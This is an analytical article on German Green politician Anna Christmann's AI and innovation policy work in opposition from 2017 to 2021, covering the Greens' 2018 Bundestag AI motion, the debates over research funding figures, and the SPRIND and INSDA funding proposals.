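# Anna Christmann on AI and innovation policy in opposition, 2017–2021

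## Christmann's role, the Green digital programme and the 2018 AI motion

Anna Christmann (born 1983) is a German politician of Alliance 90/The Greens who sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 2017 to 2025. From 2018 to 2021, when her party opposed the "grand coalition" of Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD), she spoke for the Green group on innovation and technology policy. This field covers public research funding, the agencies and foundations that help turn research into products and services, and the rules for using new technology. She was the first signatory of the Greens' November 2018 Bundestag motion on artificial intelligence (AI), which covered all of these matters.

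### Training and offices

Christmann (2024) described her career in *Bewerbung*, her application to stand again for the Bundestag. She joined the Greens in 2003 and studied political science, mathematics and economics in Heidelberg. In 2011 she completed a doctorate in political science in Switzerland, then spent two years at a centre for democracy research in Zurich. From 2013 to 2017 she worked in the science ministry of Baden-Württemberg. She entered the Bundestag in 2017 as a member for Stuttgart and joined the committee on education, research and technology assessment (the research committee). Until 2021 she also sat on the digital committee and on a subcommittee for civic engagement.

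Her time as spokesperson is harder to date. *profil:GRÜN* (2018), the magazine of the Bündnis 90/Die Grünen Bundestagsfraktion, listed her as spokesperson for innovation and technology policy and for civic engagement. That issue closed on 14 March 2018, the day the grand coalition took office, so she held the role from the start of that government at the latest. Her 2024 CV gives no end date. The role probably ended when the Greens entered government, since she left the digital committee in 2021 and moved into a government post in 2022.

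From 2022 Christmann was the federal government's coordinator for aerospace and its commissioner for start-ups and the digital economy. She sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI in 2023 and 2024. According to Berlin Science Week's *Anna Christmann*, she founded SAI Europe.

In the magazine's portraits of new members, she named "innovation and democracy" as her passion. That same month, she and Kai Gehring, the group's spokesperson for research, science and higher education, published a first criticism of the new government. *Die Pläne der neuen GroKo* (Gehring and Christmann, 2018) described the coalition's plans for science as a patchwork of individual projects with no vision behind it. She made much the same complaint about the government's AI policy in both her plenary speeches on the 2018 motion.

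### What an opposition group can do

The Greens held 67 of the 709 seats, the fewest of the six parliamentary groups. They could not pass anything against the coalition's majority, but they could put a subject on the agenda and make the government explain itself.

A parliamentary group uses a motion (Antrag) to ask the Bundestag to call on the government to act. A motion is not a bill, and it binds nobody if the Bundestag rejects it. The 2018 AI motion follows the usual format, with findings for the Bundestag to adopt followed by demands on the government. After a first debate, the Bundestag refers a motion to a lead committee and to any other committees whose fields it concerns. These advise the lead committee, which sends a recommendation and a written report to the full house. Members then vote on the recommendation rather than the motion itself, so a group that supports the motion votes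 no if the committee recommends rejecting it.

A minor interpellation (Kleine Anfrage) is a list of written questions from a parliamentary group, which the government must answer in writing. Three days after the AI motion appeared in print, Rößner, Christmann and colleagues (2018) used one, *Digitalgremien der Bundesregierung*, to ask about the many new posts and bodies for digital policy, including a minister of state for digitalisation and a cabinet committee. The answers are public, so opponents can use them too. When the research committee discussed the AI motion, the SPD cited the government's reply to a Green interpellation of July 2018 as evidence that the government was already working against autonomous weapons. The exchange is in the committee's report on the motion, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung*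 (2019).

Christmann was a member of the study commission on AI (Enquete-Kommission) throughout its work from 2018 to 2020, alongside other members of the Bundestag and outside experts. Such a commission can only make recommendations. In their 2018 AI motion, the Greens tried to give it more influence by calling for its interim results to be used continuously in government policy and its recommendations to be carried out before the next election. They had also asked for it to meet in public, which the Left supported in committee.

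### What the government had announced

In July 2018 the federal government published key points for an AI strategy, drafted by the ministries for labour, research and economic affairs. The full strategy followed in November. It ran to 47 pages and announced 3 billion euros for AI. In the research committee, the CDU/CSU said the government would provide this sum by 2025, while the government's representative said by 2023.

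The money was to pay for 100 additional professorships and a national network of at least twelve centres, four for basic research and eight for carrying results into business. The SPD also pointed to programmes for further training, support for founders coming out of universities, an agency for breakthrough innovation and a regional "future centre" in every eastern German state. The CDU/CSU defended the spread as deliberately decentralised. The liberal FDP, also in opposition, said the strategy read like a jumble of papers from different ministries and had no indicators to show whether it was working.

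The Greens' motion was dated 6 November and printed on 9 November, before the strategy was published, so they judged the government by the July key points. They acknowledged that the key points contained some important aims, but found most of the announcements vague and criticised the lack of a clear statement of instruments and budget.

### The seven headings of the 2018 AI motion

Christmann, Janecek and colleagues (2018), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, started from what German politicians call digital sovereignty, the ability of Germany and Europe to research, build and use digital technology by their own rules, without depending on American or Chinese suppliers. Only those who understand AI and are willing to invest in it, they argued, can shape it by their own social and legal standards. They presented a consistent legal framework as a precondition for using AI and not as a brake on it.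 The motion carries the names of 23 members as well as that of the whole group, and its demands fall under seven headings:

1. Create a global framework for AI: the government should work for a dialogue under the United Nations, an international AI summit on the model of the climate conferences, and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.
2. Build strong research sites and link them across Europe: the government should fund independent AI institutes, chosen in open competition on scientific criteria, each with a theme of its own.
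3. Make Germany and Europe more attractive to AI experts and promote AI skills: universities and institutes should be free to pay more, a joint European doctoral programme should start, and lasting programmes should bring more women into the field.
4. Promote innovation and its transfer, and direct both towards sustainability and the common good: small and medium-sized firms should get tax relief for research, the energy use of computing should fall, and a new non-profit foundation should pay for social and ecological applications.
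5. Build a secure data infrastructure and promote open data and open source: authorities should publish traffic, weather and environmental data free of charge and in machine-readable form, while strict protection for personal data stays in place.
6. Promote transparent AI systems that do not discriminate, within a suitable ethical and legal framework: the law should set high requirements for algorithms that decide about citizens, and lighter ones where less is at stake.
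7. Keep developing the AI strategy with the Bundestag and civil society: the government should set measurable indicators of success and consult the public beyond an online questionnaire.

The headings contain 39 lettered points in total. Seventeen are under the fifth and sixth headings, on data and rules, and 14 are under the second to fourth, on research, skills and innovation.

### First debate, 30 November 2018

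The Bundestag set aside 38 minutes on a Friday for four motions, which its *Plenarprotokoll 19/69* (2018) lists together. They were the Greens' AI motion, one motion each from the FDP and the right-wing AfD, and a second Green motion, by Katja Keul, on autonomous weapons and the European Defence Fund.

Christmann spoke first and said that the Bundestag was debating a motion on AI for the first time. She then addressed the fear of a superintelligence that reduces people to extras in a world run by machines. AI, she said, was a technology that helps with concrete problems, not a superpower descending on humanity. Her examples were route planning, farming with far less pesticide, and cancer detection, where she said machines already did better than people. René Röspel of the SPD interjected that this was not true.

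Christmann highlighted three demands from the motion: 100 million euros for a European research network in 2019, the innovation foundation, and a global process modelled on the climate summits, with a ban on autonomous weapons. By then the government had its own plan, which she said had no priorities, timetable or vision. She added that she knew of no federal AI strategy worth the name. Members of the FDP and the AfD joined the applause. She closed by saying that "whoever thinks of AI in national terms will fail", a reference to the cover of the government's paper, where the letters "K" and "I" (for Künstliche Intelligenz) stood in the national colours above the words "AI made in Germany".

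Andreas Steier replied for the CDU/CSU that the Bundestag was not discussing AI for the first time, since the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) had begun its work thirty years earlier under Chancellor Helmut Kohl. Christmann's claim had been about motions, so the reply did not quite address it. Steier also described the new centres and professorships, and said Germany's strength was development across the whole country rather than only at a few points. Uwe Kamann of the AfD agreed with Christmann on one point, that the government's paper was not a strategy at all.

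### The research committee, 12 December 2018

The motion went to the research committee as lead committee and to nine others. Christmann was one of six rapporteurs, one from each group, who signed the report. The report attributes arguments to groups rather than individual speakers, so the Green position it records is the group's, even where it closely resembles her speeches.

The Greens presented the seven points that mattered most to them, beginning with the AI summit. The report's summary of the motion lists only six headings and leaves out the first, on the global framework. The Greens also explained why they had not waited for the study commission. Its two years would allow a broad debate about where AI is useful, but they thought international developments already called for decisions.

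The SPD acknowledged the hard work in the motion and called its orientation towards European values a more intelligent approach, but thought the Greens should have waited for the strategy and then responded to it. It said that much of what the Greens wanted was now in the government's plan, and that the motions before the committee did not mention further training.

The CDU/CSU disagreed on substance. It wanted to build a national network first and then expand into neighbouring countries, whereas the Greens wanted to start with Europe. The CDU/CSU also feared that early over-regulation would restrict the freedom of research, and preferred to let the study commission lay the groundwork.

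Among the opposition groups, the FDP agreed with much of the motion, especially on networks, open data and higher pay for top researchers, but thought it gave the state too big a role. The AfD found parts of it ideological and warned that cooperation with France and Britain could drain German know-how. The Left supported the focus on sustainability and the common good, which it did not expect companies to provide. It rejected the race for leadership that it saw in every national AI strategy.

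All ten committees recommended rejection, though the groups did not vote the same way in each.

| Vote | For the motion | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research (lead), Foreign Affairs, Economic Affairs, Family, Transport, Digital Agenda | Greens, Left | CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD | FDP |
| Interior | Greens | CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD, Left | FDP |
| Defence | Greens | CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD | FDP, Left |
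| Environment | Greens, Left | CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD, FDP | none |
| European Union | Greens, Left | CDU/CSU, SPD, FDP | AfD |
| Full Bundestag, 15 February 2019 | Greens, Left | CDU/CSU, SPD, AfD | FDP |

In the lead committee, the Left praised the motion and voted for it, but it withheld its support in the two committees that deal with police and the armed forces. The report gives no reason for this.

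### Final debate, 15 February 2019

By February the debate was mainly about the government's strategy. Christmann began with Carlos Moedas, the EU commissioner for research, who had visited the research committee that week. He had reminded her that the worldwide internet was invented in Europe, at the physics laboratory CERN, but that few of its applications had come from Europe (Bundestag, 2019). She saw a second chance in AI because it still depended on basic research, where Europe was strong, but said the government was wasting this chance on small activities, "20 AI trainers here and 12 centres there". She also said it was ignoring ELLIS and CLAIRE, two initiatives by European researchers to link AI laboratories across borders. She called for more women in AI development and said that when the Greens had asked what the government was doing about this, it had mainly mentioned Girls' Day,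 an annual careers day for schoolgirls.

Nadine Schön (CDU/CSU) called the criticism misplaced because the DFKI was taking the lead in CLAIRE. Christmann called back to ask whether she was listening at all. Schön's example showed that a German institute was active in a European network, but it only partly answered Christmann's complaint that the government gave such networks no support. Schön's colleague Ronja Kemmer said that AI made in Germany and AI made in Europe belonged together, and teased the Greens for complaining first that there was no strategy and then that there was one.

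Röspel asked whether it made sense to fight over instruments at all. He suggested that the coalition should be open to good proposals from the opposition, and that the opposition should say where the government's strategy was going well. Soon afterwards, the Bundestag adopted the recommendation to reject the Green motion. Röspel's SPD, the CDU/CSU and the AfD voted for the recommendation, the Greens and the Left voted against it, and the FDP abstained. The minutes record the vote by group and give no count of members.

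Fourteen weeks had passed since the motion appeared in print. Governing groups in the Bundestag seldom vote for opposition motions, whatever is in them, so the coalition's stated reasons are a better guide to what it thought of the demands than the result. The substantive disagreement was with the CDU/CSU, which wanted to build up national strength before European structures and worried about early regulation. The SPD objected mostly to the timing and to what the motion left out.

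### The Greens' wider digital programme

In March 2018 the group's leaders, Katrin Göring-Eckardt and Anton Hofreiter, named six fields in which they wanted their members to work across departmental lines. Digitalisation was the third. They asked where AI and robots are desirable and where they dehumanise sensitive areas of life, and how politics should respond to algorithms that make life easier but also deeply affect people's lives. They wrote that neither fear nor naive enthusiasm for technology was a good guide. The passage focuses on fairness, solidarity and security, and does not mention research funding or start-ups.

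Several members divided the field among themselves. Konstantin von Notz, a deputy chair of the group, coordinated its work on civil rights, democracy and law. Tabea Rößner spoke on internet and consumer policy, Katja Keul spoke on legal policy and disarmament, and Danyal Bayaz covered start-ups. Dieter Janecek sat on the economic affairs committee and by June 2019 was the group's lead member on the digital committee. The first signatures under the AI motion follow this division, with Christmann followed by Janecek, Rößner, Bayaz, Gehring and von Notz. Keul did not sign it and put her demands on weapons in the separate motion. The signatures do not show who drafted which demand.

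Janecek also worked on the link between digital technology and the environment. *Digitalisierung und Ökologie* (Janecek, Nestle and colleagues, 2019) opened with the climate crisis, the stalled energy transition and the lack of change in transport. Its five authors covered digital affairs, energy, urban transport, climate and farming. Christmann was not among them, though the AI motion had already called for a national strategy on energy-saving computing.

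The text closest to the motion comes from her home state, where the Greens led the government. On 9 January 2019, between the committee vote and the final debate, the Green group in the Baden-Württemberg state parliament adopted the position paper *Für eine Künstliche Intelligenz, die Mensch und Umwelt hilft*. It shares the motion's basic argument that anyone who wants to help shape a technology must first master it, and that Europe needs its own path between Chinese surveillance and American corporations that look only to the market. Both texts support ELLIS and a Franco-German research network, call for public data to be opened, and reject autonomous weapons.

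The state group, however, was supporting a government, which shows in its praise for the Cyber Valley, an alliance of a Max Planck institute, the universities of Tübingen and Stuttgart, companies and foundations. It called the alliance a hotspot whose work on machine learning was among the most cited in the world. A month earlier, the Green group in Berlin had told the research committee that the research there was of a very high standard, but that single sites such as this were not enough to give Germany international appeal.

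The state group was more cautious than the motion about rules for business. It suggested voluntary commitments, audits and a seal of quality, and wanted a broad debate before any further regulation, whereas the motion called for legal requirements that would also cover credit scoring by private firms. The state group went further than the motion on side effects, warning that self-driving cars could increase traffic in cities. It was also more specific about medicine, saying that patients should decide on their treatment and that doctors should remain liable for diagnoses made with the help of AI.

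Christmann's speeches are the best evidence of her own emphasis, and they focus more on innovation policy than the group's programme did. In both, she put European research first and asked for money for social innovation. She took up hardly any of the 17 points on data and rules. The closest she came was a call for more women developers, which overlaps with a point on mixed teams under the sixth heading. This does not necessarily mean that she thought these points less important, since she had only a few minutes each time and von Notz and Rößner were responsible for civil rights and internet policy. Her emphasis is close to that of Grüne Landtag Baden-Württemberg's *Potenziale entfalten, Fortschritt neu denken* (2019), a September 2019 paper in which the state group called for innovation to secure prosperity, protect the climate and hold society together.

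## Research funding and digital sovereignty in Europe

Christmann put a European research network first in both her plenary speeches. The proposal follows from an argument about digital sovereignty at the start of the 2018 AI motion. The Greens wanted the federal government to pay for the network. The coalition disputed their account of the budget and their idea of starting with Europe.

### The sovereignty argument

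Christmann and colleagues argued in five steps:

1. AI is already changing companies, public authorities and research, so politicians urgently need to give it a direction.
2. Only those who understand AI in all its facets, and are willing to invest in technological leadership, can shape it by their own social, political, legal and ethical rules and avoid depending on American or Chinese suppliers.
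3. Sovereignty is therefore a necessary condition for AI that can compete internationally and still serve European, ecological, democratic and social aims. It also helps the public to accept the technology.
4. Without determined European investment, East Asia and Silicon Valley will go on setting the conditions for AI.
5. Germany therefore has to pool its efforts with its European partners, and a purely national strategy is not enough.

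The argument depends mostly on the claim that only those who master AI can shape it, which the signatories stated without giving an example. The claim is too strong as a general rule, because a large market can regulate a technology that it mostly imports. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, binds American companies that serve European customers. The claim is more convincing for decisions that laws hardly affect, such as which problems researchers work on or which applications a supplier develops. Christmann made this narrower claim in February 2019, when she told the Bundestag that people who share European values should develop machine learning, because it could then help with ecological and social problems.

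The signatories gave more support to their warning about East Asia and Silicon Valley, pointing to surveillance in China, the market power of American digital companies, and the AI strategies that China, France, Canada, the United States and others had published in the previous eighteen months. These examples explain why a democracy might not want to leave AI to others, but they do not show how much Europe would have to spend to change the balance, or that Germany could not do it alone. The signatories called a coordinated European approach absolutely necessary without comparing what Germany and Europe could each raise.

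They rejected a "blind race" with the United States or China, but this is in tension with their call for investment in technological leadership and their warning that Germany was falling behind. In her speech of 30 November 2018, Christmann described the goal as a third way, neither authoritarian nor designed to promote the largest possible monopolies (Bundestag, 2018). She said Germany had to master AI and know what it wanted to use it for. This description explains how the European route would differ from the others, but not whether Europe has to be ahead to follow it.

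### Institutes and pay

The largest sum in the motion was 100 million euros, which the government was to provide in 2019 for independent AI institutes with links across Europe. Christmann and her colleagues contrasted this with the 500,000 euros the government had planned for a Franco-German research network, which they considered far too little. The comparison is uneven because the smaller sum was for one network between two countries, while the larger was for founding several institutes.

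The figure of 100 million euros appears to come from ELLIS (the European Lab for Learning and Intelligent Systems), which had proposed spending that much every year on a European flagship project. CLAIRE (the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe) had also made proposals. In her November speech, Christmann said that only a clear vision of "AI made in Europe" would bring the best minds to the continent.

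The government was to choose the institutes' sites by scientific competition. The institutes would work across disciplines, and ethical, legal and social questions would be central at all of them. This last condition matters for the sovereignty argument because mastering a technology does not by itself ensure that anyone uses it for social or ecological ends.

The institutes would also be non-profit, free to spend their money on higher salaries or on computing. The Greens named two models, the Vector Institute for AI in Canada and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) in Heidelberg. According to the research committee's report to the Bundestag, the Green group asked the government whether it considered these worth copying. The government did not answer the question, replying only that it had worked with strong partners such as the Vector Institute for years. On pay, it said that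 public research could not match private-sector salaries under existing conditions. It would instead try to offer attractive working conditions, and to change the law governing how freely research institutes can use their budgets.

The SPD objected more specifically that researchers at EMBL paid no tax in Germany and that the laboratory did basic research, so it might be a poor model for a strategy meant to promote technologies and build up companies. The tax objection shows that Germany could not simply copy EMBL's terms for a national institute, but the point about basic research is weaker because the motion also called for surrounding all research centres with companies, start-ups and advisers on technology transfer.

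The government's own network relied more on existing centres. When the Greens asked how it had arrived at twelve centres, the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2019) replied that seven were already in place: four for machine learning, two for big data, and the DFKI. An international panel would advise on developing them and could recommend more. Asked whether it wanted to strengthen the strongest sites or spread its support widely, the government said both, whereas the Greens' competition would have forced a choice between sites.

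### Computing, doctoral students and women in AI

Christmann and colleagues wanted German research to be internationally competitive, from supercomputing centres to AI chips. They asked the government to support and help finance a joint European undertaking for high-performance computing. They also proposed a doctoral programme with European partners, with conferences, competitions and shared courses to bring together researchers from different countries.

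Janecek, Christmann and colleagues (2018) returned to dependence on chips and cloud services in a minor interpellation on the government's AI strategy. *Schwerpunkte und stringente Umsetzung der Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz der Bundesregierung*, with Christmann as second signatory, put 72 questions to the government. They asked why it did not focus on decentralised AI, meaning devices that work without a connection to databases in the cloud. They argued that cars and other networked machines would increasingly need such systems, and that the market suited Germany's many smaller digital and electronics firms. The government replied that AI development did not follow a distinction between central and decentralised AI, and promised to support AI in autonomous systems across the board.

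The CDU/CSU shared some of this concern. In February 2019 Andreas Steier called for chip development and production in Germany to keep more of the value in the country and close a gap in data security. The motion, by contrast, placed high-performance computing in a European undertaking.

To support women, the motion proposed approaching girls at school, mentoring in research and business, more visible role models, and a competition among universities for the best courses designed for women. When the Greens asked what the government was doing, it listed a programme for women professors, mentoring, an initiative against stereotypes in career choice, and Girls' Day. It added that women headed one of the machine-learning centres and, since 1 February 2019, the DFKI. Christmann's remark two weeks later that the government had mainly mentioned Girls' Day was somewhat pointed given this list, although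 Girls' Day was the only measure for which it gave figures. More than 1.8 million girls had taken part since 2001, and a third of participating companies said they had later received applications from them, but neither figure measures how many women went on to work in AI.

### Open data and open source

Christmann and colleagues regarded access to large amounts of data as a central condition for developing AI, and said that Germany and Europe had only rudimentary infrastructure for it. Public authorities held large amounts of data that nobody outside could use, much of it unrelated to individuals. The Greens wanted the law to require authorities to publish such data without waiting for a request, under a free licence, and to make it easy to find. Their examples were traffic, weather and environmental data, as well as court judgments and land register entries, subject to the rights of the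 people concerned.

They also asked for support for open standards, which let products from different suppliers work together, and called open interfaces, open science and open-source software (programs whose code anyone may inspect and reuse) important conditions for innovation. They gave competition as their reason. Open standards also serve sovereignty, because customers who can switch suppliers depend less on any one of them, but they did not make this argument in the motion.

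The Bundesregierung answered that the law already required authorities directly under the federal government to publish the data they collected, with exceptions for personal data and security. It expected more data to follow because a transition period had ended in July 2018. On open standards, it described how national and European standards bodies coordinate in a business-led process, but did not say what it would do to keep the resulting standards open.

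The parties were fairly close on public data. Nadine Schön (CDU/CSU) told the Bundestag in February that the state should make better use of open data. But she objected to an SPD proposal to make companies with market power share their data. She feared that it would also affect successful medium-sized firms and that large corporations would help themselves to the data.

### 50, 142 or 500 million euros

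In the November debate, Christmann accused the government of putting its 3 billion euros "in the shop window" while budgeting 50 million for 2019. Röspel called out to ask what the Greens would do with 100 million. Steier then said that Christmann had called 3 billion a small sum, and that the 2019 budget already contained 500 million. Christmann interjected that she had actually said the government was not spending the money.

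According to the Bundestag minutes, Röspel gave a third version later in the same debate, saying that 500 million euros would be available over the coming years, starting with 50 million in 2019. He contrasted this with the 500,000 euros in the Green motion, although that figure had referred only to the Franco-German network. In committee on 12 December, the SPD set out to correct the Greens and put the total for 2019 at 142.2 million euros.

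The written answers to the Greens' interpellation, which the research ministry sent on 1 February 2019, make it possible to reconcile these figures. Janecek and colleagues had asked which projects the 50 million was for and which budget lines paid for measures already under way. The Bundesregierung listed the lines one by one:

| Part of the 2019 federal budget | Million euros |
|---|---|
| Economic affairs ministry (10 + 19.9) | 29.9 |
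| Labour ministry (0.34 + 0.5) | 0.84 |
| Research ministry (61 + 0.5) | 61.5 |
| Additional AI money in the general budget | 50 |
| Total spending planned for 2019 | 142.24 |
| Permission to commit money for later years | 450 |

Christmann counted only the additional 50 million, while the SPD also included what three ministries had set aside for AI in their own budgets. In committee, the Greens replied that these budgets had not grown significantly, so only 50 million of the promised 3 billion was new. Both counts are correct, because the SPD was counting everything the government planned to spend on AI in 2019 and Christmann only what the new strategy had added.

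Steier did not explain his figure of 500 million euros. It matches the sum of the 50 million and the 450 million in commitment authorisations, which allow ministries to sign contracts in one year for payments due in later years. The government itself wrote that the 2019 budget provided 500 million. On this reading, the budget did contain 500 million, but ministries could spend only a tenth of it that year. In February, Steier said that 50 million was available for 2019. His figure may instead come from the 3 billion spread over six years, which critics in the press had converted to 500 million a year.

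The government reported that, under the budget, the 50 million euros could not be spent until the ministries agreed on an overall plan, which they were still drafting. Christmann cited this answer in her second speech, saying that the government had advertised 3 billion but did not even know what to do with this year's 50 million. Röspel replied that Germany was already spending over 140 million euros on AI, in addition to the regular funding of research institutions. But his figure included the blocked 50 million, so only about 92 million came from the ministries' own budgets.

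The delay supports Christmann's complaint that the strategy lacked a plan for its money, but it also raises doubt about her own demand. In November Röspel had predicted that ministries would fail to spend even the 50 million in 2019, because it was a large amount and research needs steady funding. The Greens wanted to spend twice as much that year on institutes that did not yet exist, at sites that still had to win a competition. Their motion gives no timetable for this.

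The Bundesregierung also could not yet break the 3 billion down by year or say how much would go to new rather than existing measures. It added that the sum would include money for its general goal of raising research spending to 3.5 per cent of economic output, so it remained unclear from the answer how much was extra money for AI.

Comparisons with other countries were no firmer. In committee, the government said that the United States was providing 10 billion euros over five years, three quarters of it for the military, and China 5 billion by 2030. Relative to the size of its economy, Germany was spending no less than either. In the February debate, Daniela Kluckert of the FDP said that China was investing thirty times as much as Germany. The two claims about China differ widely, and neither speaker named a source. The debates did not settle whether the Greens were right that Germany was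 falling behind financially.

### Germany first or Europe first

The CDU/CSU, which wanted to link German sites first, pointed out in committee that a Franco-German centre was planned and that France, like Germany, preferred several linked sites to a single central one. Janecek and colleagues asked the government whether "AI made in Germany" conflicted with its wish to strengthen "AI made in Europe". The government saw no conflict, arguing that Germany had to be strong and independent to play a part in Europe.

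This reply resembles the Greens' own argument that Europe must be strong in AI before it can shape the technology in the world. The government likewise held that Germany must be strong in AI before it can shape the technology in Europe. The two sides disagreed about where that strength comes from. If the best research depends on scale and on attracting people from abroad, a European network should come first. If it grows out of close contact between laboratories and local industry, as Steier argued, national centres are a reasonable start. Neither side offered evidence that would settle the question.

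The written answer supports Christmann on ELLIS and CLAIRE. The government said that the initiatives had not addressed their proposals to it, that EU members had neither discussed nor decided whether to pursue them, and that it would comment in due course. Schön had cited the DFKI's role in CLAIRE in reply to Christmann, but that role did not commit the government to the network. The government's argument that such a project needs a joint European decision is fair, but it does not explain why Germany could not have proposed that decision. Christmann was asking for something close to this when she called for a clear initiative on European AI development.

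Members also disagreed about how good German research was. Manja Schüle (SPD) said in February that the Greens had claimed in committee that German AI researchers played no role internationally, and asked whether they thought the DFKI, with its 1,000 scientists from 60 nations, was a nursery. The Bundestag committee's report on the December meeting records a narrower claim by the Green group that hardly any German researchers appeared at the leading international conferences, and that none of the few European institutions at one major American machine learning conference was German.

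The Bundesregierung rejected this measure. It wrote that conferences in the United States favoured American speakers and papers, and that Europe produced 28 per cent of the world's peer-reviewed AI articles, ahead of China with 21 and the United States with 17. These figures describe Europe rather than Germany, and they do not account for the articles' influence. The government's representative had told the committee in December that the number of publications alone was no sign of successful research. If anything, the figures support the Greens' argument, since they make Europe look like a serious competitor without showing that Germany is one.

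At the end of the February debate, Röspel asked whether Germany had to aim for world market leadership at all, or should first decide what kind of society it wanted and then how AI could help people live better. He said that the United States had four times as many people as Germany and that China had 1.4 billion to Germany's 80 million, and asked whether Germany could really spend seventeen times as much to draw level with China. His SPD colleague Falko Mohrs had said in the same debate that Germany and Europe should become world market leaders, so the party did not have a single view. Janecek applauded part of Röspel's speech.

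The population figures strengthen the Green case for acting through Europe, which the motion made without numbers. Röspel's question about the goal is harder for the Greens to answer. They agreed that AI should serve society and the environment, and in committee they warned that national competitions set countries against each other. But they also argued that these aims required technological leadership. Röspel thought it possible to pursue them without becoming the leader, and the motion does not say how far behind Europe could be and still set its own rules.

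In June 2020 the coalition raised its planned AI spending up to 2025 from 3 to 5 billion euros as part of its pandemic stimulus package. In 2023 an ELLIS institute started work in Tübingen, in Christmann's home state, and the private Hector Foundation committed 100 million euros to it.

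## Public funding for breakthrough, social and ecological innovation

Turning research results into products and services usually requires funding from outside the research institute. In the fourth part of the 2018 AI motion, Christmann and colleagues gave two reasons why private investors may not provide it. Projects that could change a whole market often carry a high risk of failure, which deters investors even when the possible gain is large. More ordinary projects with a social or ecological benefit may work well but earn less than conventional funders expect.

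For risky projects, the signatories relied on SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation that the government was already planning, and asked for changes to it. For useful projects with low returns, they proposed a new non-profit foundation, INSDA. Separate instruments make sense because a risky project may pay for itself if it succeeds, while a project with low returns needs support even if it succeeds. The motion doesn't estimate how many projects fail for either reason.

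### How SPRIND was meant to work

In the summer of 2018, Christmann had been the first signatory of a minor interpellation with 35 questions to the government about the agency. The Greens wrote that Germany was good at incremental innovation, the gradual improvement of existing products, but had no funding designed for breakthroughs. The Bundesregierung's *Förderung bahnbrechender Innovationen* (2018) largely accepted this. It gave the mp3 audio format, the cervical cancer vaccine and a magnetic effect used in hard disks as examples of German research that others had often brought to market abroad.

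According to the same answer, the agency would work in four steps:

1. It would hold public competitions for solutions to a defined problem, and fund outstanding projects that carry research results into use.
2. Experts from research and business would manage the programmes.
3. They would move money during the work to the projects most likely to solve the problem.
4. The agency would support a project until it was ready for the market, and put it in touch with industry and venture capital investors.

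The Greens included social innovations in their definition of a breakthrough, while the government defined one by its radical technological novelty, its high potential to change markets, or both. A new way of organising care for the elderly could meet the Greens' definition without new technology, but it would meet the government's only if it had a high potential to change a market.

Christmann and her colleagues also asked how independent the agency would be. The research minister, Anja Karliczek, had promised it exceptional freedom. The federal government replied that it was looking for the legal form that would best secure its steering and control, and did not say how much freedom would remain. It had not yet worked out the annual budget either. The Greens had pointed out that the 2018 federal budget contained no money for the agency. In August 2018 the cabinet approved the plan, with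 about 1 billion euros for the first ten years.

The government had intended to found the agency in 2018, but SPRIND started only in December 2019, in Leipzig. In June 2019 the Bundestag had elected two of its members, Stefan Kaufmann (CDU/CSU) and Manja Schüle (SPD), to the supervisory board (*Plenarprotokoll 19/107*, 2019). Both belonged to the governing coalition, so the opposition won neither seat.

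### The cyber agency and the European question

The defence and interior ministries were planning a second agency, for disruptive innovation in cybersecurity and key technologies, to serve internal and external security. The federal government told the Greens that the two agencies would use similar methods but remain separate institutions. It was also considering letting the cyber agency keep the intellectual property it paid for, so that the agency could decide how to use it and earn money from sales. The cyber agency started in 2020 and is based in Halle.

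The Greens had asked the government to make this separation clear. They cited DARPA, the research agency of the American defence department, as proof that targeted public funding can produce breakthroughs, but did not want to copy it. They wanted Germany to concentrate on civilian projects and find a European answer. For SPRIND, the government's plan met the demand for a civilian focus. The interpellation does not reject the cyber agency itself.

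The Greens had less success on European cooperation. They asked about a joint agency with France and about the Joint European Disruptive Initiative, which had proposed Franco-German pilot projects for 2018. The German government ruled out a binational institute because such an institute would have to apply two legal systems, and declined to take part in the initiative because it was private. The government preferred national agencies that coordinate their work, and had agreed with France to prepare a linked innovation competition.

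It also pointed to the pilot phase of the European Innovation Council, an EU funding scheme with 2.7 billion euros for about 1,000 projects from 2018 to 2020. This scheme weakens the case for turning SPRIND into a European funder, though the government conceded that EU programmes lacked the speed and flexibility to carry a breakthrough from idea to market. When the Greens called for a stronger European orientation four months later, they did not specify whether they meant joint funding, a joint institution or only more cooperation.

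### Sustainability and open-ended funding

The motion also demanded that SPRIND focus clearly on sustainable development, which conflicted with the federal government's plan. The government wanted the agency to be open to any topic, discipline or technology, and warned that rigid themes could tie it to familiar paths. The agency could still take up projects on climate change or scarce resources if they met the general conditions.

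An agency that required every application to serve sustainability could miss some of the breakthroughs it was meant to find, as the government's own examples show. The vaccine would have passed a test of social benefit from the start, but the magnetic effect would have been hard to judge before anyone had found a use for it, and a new format for compressing music would probably have failed.

A focus can also be a problem to solve. An agency might offer a prize for storing electricity over several weeks and leave the method to the applicants. The government described its competitions as tasks with no prescribed solution. DARPA and ARPA-E, an American energy research agency that the government also mentioned, both pursue breakthroughs within a set mission. On this reading, the Greens' demand is compatible with openness about methods, but it still leaves less money for ideas that fit no mission.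 The motion does not set a share of the budget for the focus, so it is unclear how much would have remained for such ideas.

### INSDA, the proposed foundation

Christmann and colleagues wanted the federal government to set up INSDA for "sustainability and social digital applications", with an emphasis on AI. According to the Bundestag report, the Green group in the research committee compared it with foundations in Britain and Sweden. Christmann named Nesta as the British model. Nesta began in 1998 as a public body endowed by the national lottery and later became an independent charity.

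Christmann's example of what such funding could achieve was AI-supported first aid for heart attacks. It illustrates the argument well because patients get most of the benefit and the developer may get little of it. But a health service could also buy such a system, and the developer might then earn enough without a foundation's support. Whether a useful application needs a grant therefore depends partly on whether a public customer exists. The signatories did not discuss public purchasing as an alternative.

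They also left open how much money INSDA would receive and who would choose the projects. The funding matters for the comparison with Nesta, which had its own income from an endowment. A foundation that depended on annual federal grants would be closer to an ordinary funding programme.

### D.Innova

Christmann returned to the transfer of research into practice in January 2020, when she and Gehring headed a motion called "From the lab into practice". Later that year she was first signatory of another motion, for a technology task force that would put innovations to use quickly and help the country prepare for crises. The research committee reported on this motion in the Bundestag's *Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2020).

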